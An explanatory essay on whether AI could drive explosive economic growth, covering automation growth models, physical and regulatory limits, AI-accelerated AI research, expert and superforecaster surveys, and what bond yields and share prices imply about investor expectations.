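Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, first tried to measure how much past growth came from automation. They estimated that American businesses would have lost 87% of their total factor productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Most of the benefit came from handing more tasks to machines, which improve faster than people. They dated the automation of particular tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement".

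Some of their calculations show small gains. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. With an elasticity of 0.5, making everything that software does infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they assume is a third of the economy, would raise output by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3. These figures assume that the freed workers stay idle, so the gains would be larger if those workers moved to other jobs.

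They then simulated the future, with machines gradually taking over both production and research.

| Simulation | Early growth | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve as they have across American business | about 2% a year | 2.5% in 2075 |
| Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry | 4.2% a year | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |

In the slower simulation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at its old rate. Whether machines eventually do every task makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. In the faster simulation, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

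Jones and Tonetti emphasise how slow the growth explosion is even in their faster simulation. But growth in that simulation still passes 6.8% a year, the rate required for change on the scale of industrialisation, in the 2030s. The simulation starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it describes what would happen if machines everywhere began improving like computers, which they have not done.

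Another paper by Charles Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), makes a related point about research. Computers can invert matrices (solve large sets of equations) extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrices are worth inverting. Faster growth would require AI to take over the vast majority of the research steps that people still do.

Critics reply that AI will reach the remaining tasks sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones's fastest scenario now reaches 13% growth by 2040, and predicts at least 30% on the assumption that automation will come earlier than Jones expects. The elasticity could also be higher in the long run than past data suggest, because companies would have a strong reason to redesign their work to avoid any step that only people could do, as factory owners eventually redesigned their buildings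 to suit electric motors. But these replies may not apply to some work. People may still want a human kindergarten teacher, for example, even if a machine could do the job.

### Physical limits, regulation and demand

An economy growing by 30% a year would double in less than three years, but a new power supply can take four years or more to build. At today's building speeds, a shortage of electricity would be enough to prevent such growth. Machines could do some of the construction, and the economy could grow in ways that use less energy. But machines would also have to speed up mining, manufacturing and testing at the same time, and better planning can't remove the time needed to run clinical trials or for concrete to set.

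Physical limits are a much stronger objection to explosive growth than to industrialisation-scale change. At the slower rate of 6.8% a year, output doubles in about 11 years, which is long enough to build power stations and mines. Natural resources also account for only a small share of income now, though that share would rise if they became scarce and had no substitutes.

Governments could restrict AI before it reaches most of the economy. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The usual counterargument is that a country that restricted AI would fall behind others. An economy growing by 30% a year could start at a tenth of the size of one growing by 3% and catch up in about ten years. That gives governments a powerful reason to allow AI, but only once they can see such growth somewhere. Regulation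 could prevent any country from reaching it, especially if the few countries that make advanced chips agreed to limit them.

Demand is another possible limit. If AI replaced most workers, many people might be unable to buy what it produced, and the machines' owners might not want 14 times as much of everything. Growth models mostly avoid this by assuming that people spend or invest all income. Owners could spend it on new products, research and more machines, and governments could tax the owners and give the money to other people. However, services that only people can provide would still be a bottleneck, because extra spending on them would mostly raise their prices.

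### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes tests, based on other economic data, for whether growth is about to accelerate in this way. The singularity is the point at which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. As it approaches, productivity growth should rise, capital should earn a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. The amount of capital relative to output should also rise, and businesses should find it easier to replace labour with machines.

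Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and published an updated version of the paper in 2021. According to a forum summary of the later version, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up, and Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now update the indicators every month. In July 2026, their *Tracking the economic singularity* reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". This is evidence against claims that the acceleration has already begun, but weaker evidence against forecasts for the 2030s or 2040s, because the indicators mostly change after machines have started replacing workers on a large scale.

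Some of the tests could also give a false alarm, because the data-centre boom increases computing capital whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for it. Capital's share of income is harder to raise just by building data centres. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it has risen from 33% to 42% in American business since 2000, but it would have to go much higher before the feedback described earlier became dominant.

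### AI that speeds up AI research

AI may accelerate its own development well before it transforms the wider economy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff used early chatbots for short pieces of code, and that by 2025 and 2026 agents were writing whole files. Its engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The coding studies showed that lines of code rise far more than finished software does, so this increase isn't an eightfold gain in research.

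More direct tests of research ability have produced mixed results. In one comparison of research decisions at Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and each further 1% cost roughly $2,500 in labour. The AI models could each spend up to $10,000 but made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. They started from a version that people had heavily optimised, so few easy improvements were left.

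Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that quickly picks the apples it can reach, while people still have to pick the higher ones. A new model could therefore bring a burst of improvements that fades once it has made all those it can. Progress would speed up again only if later models could make harder improvements.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. By that they mean that AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more researchers or computing power. The condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

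return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

They put the return to research at 1, meaning that doubling the amount of research eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. They chose this value because efficiency and the resources devoted to research had both been roughly tripling every year. From Epoch's data, they estimated that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the amount of effective research, which requires a 15% increase for each point.

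The actual effect appears to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research by about 48%, not 100%, so the feedback would help but would gradually weaken unless developers kept adding resources.

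This result is very rough, and changing one input can reverse it. The paper cites a more recent estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the feedback would already sustain itself. But the fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If the true gain is twofold, each point adds only about 4%, which is below both thresholds. Figures for how much the companies spend on running AI agents for research would help to narrow the range, but nobody outside the companies has them.

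The effect also seems to be growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. METR later found that AI's help accounted for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which also suggests that the effect is growing. This finding doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself, since Anthropic was still adding people and computing power. Two of the economists who worked on the paper wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they could not rule out a rapid and lasting acceleration.

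A shortage of computing power could interrupt the acceleration that comes from using AI to do AI research. If a developer's experiments already use all its chips, adding a thousand AI researchers may mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to run.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI development would not necessarily spread to the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin with narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers could then improve their algorithms faster and faster while the same models remained poor at messier work, such as running a hospital or a building site. Growth on the scale of industrialisation would require models, and probably robots, to do much of that work too.

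## What expert surveys and financial markets predict

Growth models can show what would follow if AI did most of the world's work, but not how likely that is. Researchers have asked AI specialists, economists and experienced forecasters for their estimates. Others have tried to infer investors' expectations from bond and share prices.

### When AI researchers expect machines to match people

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The group invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the final results include 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey.

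Some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when it would be possible to build machines that carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Answers collected | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
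|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

These are midpoints of very wide forecasts. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance that they would by 2047.

The latest answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its sample from.

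The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

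In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they will agree if they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement. Assuming agreement happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance of agreement, but reached 50% by 2047.

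The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. After accounting for the chance that it doesn't, the probability of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Prediction markets and projections based on computing power give earlier dates, with central estimates in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

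### How wording changes the date

In the latest round, the dates given in answer to the two AI Impacts questions are 56 years apart. They should be similar, since machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. People asked about occupations may picture surgeons or judges losing their jobs, and allow for laws and public resistance as well as what machines can do.

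*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But the AI Impacts definition requires only that such machines "could be built", whether or not anyone uses them. Both dates are therefore forecasts of a capability, not of economic change.

The survey also asked for forecasts in two ways. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, while others gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. In earlier rounds, the second method tended to produce later dates.

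The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem when it launched its panel in 2025. It asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, but first reported their answers as if they were probabilities. Someone who was certain that slow progress would win with 60% of the votes would have answered 60%, not 100%. After readers pointed out the error, the institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

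2042 is far too precise a summary of what researchers believe, because two versions of nearly the same question can produce answers half a century apart. The surveys show that many specialists think AI could match people at nearly all work within a few decades, but they don't establish whether that is more likely in the 2030s or the 2060s.

### What experts expect AI to do to society

In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts also asked researchers what would happen after machines could do every task. The median researcher gave an 80% chance that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically within 30 years, for example by a factor of ten. That is closer to a forecast of transformation, but it concerns technology rather than economic output, and the 30 years begin only once such machines exist.

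The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. They therefore saw about a one in three chance that AI's effect by 2040 will be much bigger than electricity's. The superforecasters' answers were almost the same.

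This is hard to reconcile with the dates for AGI, which imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039. The gap may partly arise because one figure is an average, which a few very confident people can pull up, while the other comes from medians. Panelists may also think AI could transform society without meeting the demanding definition of AGI. In any case, the scale measures importance in general, so a technology could rank high on it by changing politics, war or family life without raising economic growth much.

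### Economists' forecasts of growth

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants forecast average annual US GDP growth over the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, first for the future they expected, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

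In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and matches them on cost and reliability. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can assist in homes and factories anywhere. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely people would use it.

| Group | Median growth forecast, 2045–49 | Median if AI progress is rapid, 2045–49 | Typical 80% range if rapid |
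|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

No group's median was close to 30%, even with AI that outperforms people at most work. The rapid scenario would make the American economy about 25% larger by 2050 than economists otherwise expect, roughly the gain from an extra percentage point of growth a year. The typical economist, in other words, thinks AI on that level would be about as important to the economy as electricity. Economists thought this scenario only 14% likely. Even within it, growth of 6.8% a year per head, the rate for industrialisation within 30 years, is close to the top of their range, with about a one-in-ten chance over those five years.

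Economists' growth forecasts that make no assumption about AI are about one percentage point higher than the two official and institutional forecasts for the late 2040s that Karger and colleagues found, which were 1.3% and 1.6%. AI may not account for all of the difference. The economists' forecasts look more cautious when compared with recent growth, which has been about 2.4%.

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by citing the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecasts therefore rely on much of the same history as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow diffusion, so treating the two as independent evidence against rapid growth would count that history twice.

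Economists may know more than AI researchers about how technologies affect growth, but they have never observed machines that can replace most workers, and their uncertainty rises sharply in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. If the survey is right, better AI models alone won't bring economists to agree, because economists will also need to see how AI affects the industries that adopt it.

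Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers weighted the economists' answers so that the sample matched the economists invited in experience and location, but this made little difference to the results. Weighting can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure, such as a greater interest in AI among those who agreed to take part.

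People who build AI tend to expect more from it than others do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the top AI companies. Company researchers may know about unreleased models, but they have also chosen to work on AI and often own shares in their employers. A sample of 25 can't show whether inside knowledge or bias explains more of the difference.

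### How earlier forecasts turned out

The first AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), polled 352 researchers who had published at two major conferences. They expected AI to reach 20 of 32 specific milestones by 2026. Some of the individual forecasts were badly wrong, in both directions. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, which did not happen. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a difficult American mathematics competition, in about 2050, but AI systems had done so by the end of 2025.

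Participants in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The institute's 2026 panel may also prove too cautious. It forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute had already judged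 from benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Impacts forecast for machines that can do every task has also moved closer in every round, by 12 years between 2022 and 2023 alone. If forecasters used their evidence well, their revisions would be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of bias, but together with the missed benchmark forecasts they are a reason to expect capabilities somewhat sooner than the survey medians suggest.

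Shifting the economic forecasts by the same amount would be a mistake. In METR's 2025 trial, economists predicted that AI would cut programmers' working time by 39%, but it rose by 19%. One trial of early tools is limited evidence, but it shows that experts can overestimate AI's effect on work even when they underestimate its test scores. None of the long-range growth forecasts can be checked yet, and the superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that were resolved within about a year.

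### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Investors have reason to be careful because their money is at stake. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish first argued in January 2023 that long-term interest rates should show whether investors expect transformative AI. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

A woman who spends $50,000 this year and expects to be able to spend $100,000 next year would rather borrow than save, because extra money is more useful to her now. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. On that assumption, she would lend $1 today only if she got at least $2 back next year. If most people expected their incomes to rise this much, few would lend and many would want to borrow, so interest rates would rise.

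The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, expresses this as an equation:

r = ρ + σ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation, and ρ is impatience, the preference for having things sooner. Expected growth in spending per person is g, and σ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, growth of 6.8% gives 7.8%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

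Interest rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they would see no point in saving. A jump in rates could therefore reflect either expectation.

Using data from many countries, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real interest rates tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. They measured real rates with inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and elsewhere by subtracting surveyed inflation expectations from ordinary bond yields. In January 2023, 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded only about 1.5% above inflation, and the researchers concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within those 30 years.

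That conclusion is convincing if it means that investors weren't confident of transformation, but much weaker if it means they gave transformation only a small chance. The table applies the same assumptions to a 30-year bond when investors are unsure which future they will get.

| Chance that investors give to the change | Gain on the scale of electrification | Industrialisation within 30 years | Normal growth for 20 years, then 30% a year for ten |
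|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| certain | 4.0% | 7.9% | 11.7% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yearly yield of a 30-year bond, because people still want the bond in case growth stays normal. If explosive growth made everyone rich, they would have little need for the payout, so the bond loses at most a fifth of its value. That loss is spread over 30 years, which keeps the change in the yearly yield small.

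Real yields often change by that much for other reasons. US long-term real yields rose by about two percentage points in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out, as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. The actual yield of 1.5% was also only half what the formula gives for ordinary growth. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the level of yields, and a forecaster would have to rely on changes in them.

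Saving may not respond as the rule assumes, either. People may save more if they expect AI to take their jobs, or if they expect most future income to go to owners of capital. Traders who think the market is wrong can bet that long-term bond prices will fall, but they may have to wait decades to be proved right, and few can hold a bet that long.

### Bond yields after new models, and in late 2026

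In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a new model makes investors expect transformation sooner, long-term yields should rise. Instead, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds fell on average and stayed lower for weeks.

Using a standard model of how people value future income, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had either lowered their growth forecasts or come to think extreme outcomes, including both human extinction and extreme abundance, less likely. Yields could therefore have fallen partly because investors were less worried about extinction. Investors might also have expected better AI models than the ones released.

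The result counts against the idea that each release convinced investors that explosive growth was closer. But there were few major releases in those two years, and other economic news also affects bond yields over weeks. The study also ends before the models released in 2025 and 2026.

By November 2026, ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5.1%. Reports at the time attributed the high yields largely to inflation, which the Ramsey rule leaves out, so the yields are weak evidence of the rise that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish described. If investors expected inflation of 3% a year, the real yield was only about 2.1%. Even if they expected no inflation, a 5.1% yield would imply growth of about 4% a year on the assumptions used here, well short of 6.8%. Heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies can also raise real rates, whether or not the data centres the companies are building ever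 pay off.

Bond prices in late 2026 were therefore consistent with investors giving transformation within ten years a modest chance, but not with investors thinking it nearly certain. Most of the forecasters in these surveys don't give it more than a modest chance.

### Share prices

Share prices are even harder to interpret, because a share is a claim on one company's profits. As with earlier technologies, those profits can stay small while the economy gains a great deal, or they can grow at the expense of rivals.

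Investors can value a company highly even if they think it is unlikely to succeed. A company would be worth $1 trillion if it had a 5% chance of becoming worth $20 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing. If the chance fell to 3%, its shares would lose 40% of their value, slightly more than Nvidia lost between early October and early December 2026. So even if doubts about the technology caused Nvidia's entire fall, investors might have lowered their estimate of the chance of success by only two percentage points.

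Expectations of transformation could lower share prices by raising interest rates, which would reduce the present value of distant profits. A profit of $100 in 20 years is worth about $38 today to an investor who requires a 5% annual return, but only about $10 to one who requires 12%. The expected profit would have to rise more than 3.6-fold to keep the share price where it was. Investors who became convinced of explosive growth might therefore bid up companies they expected to earn large profits soon and sell those whose profits were further off.
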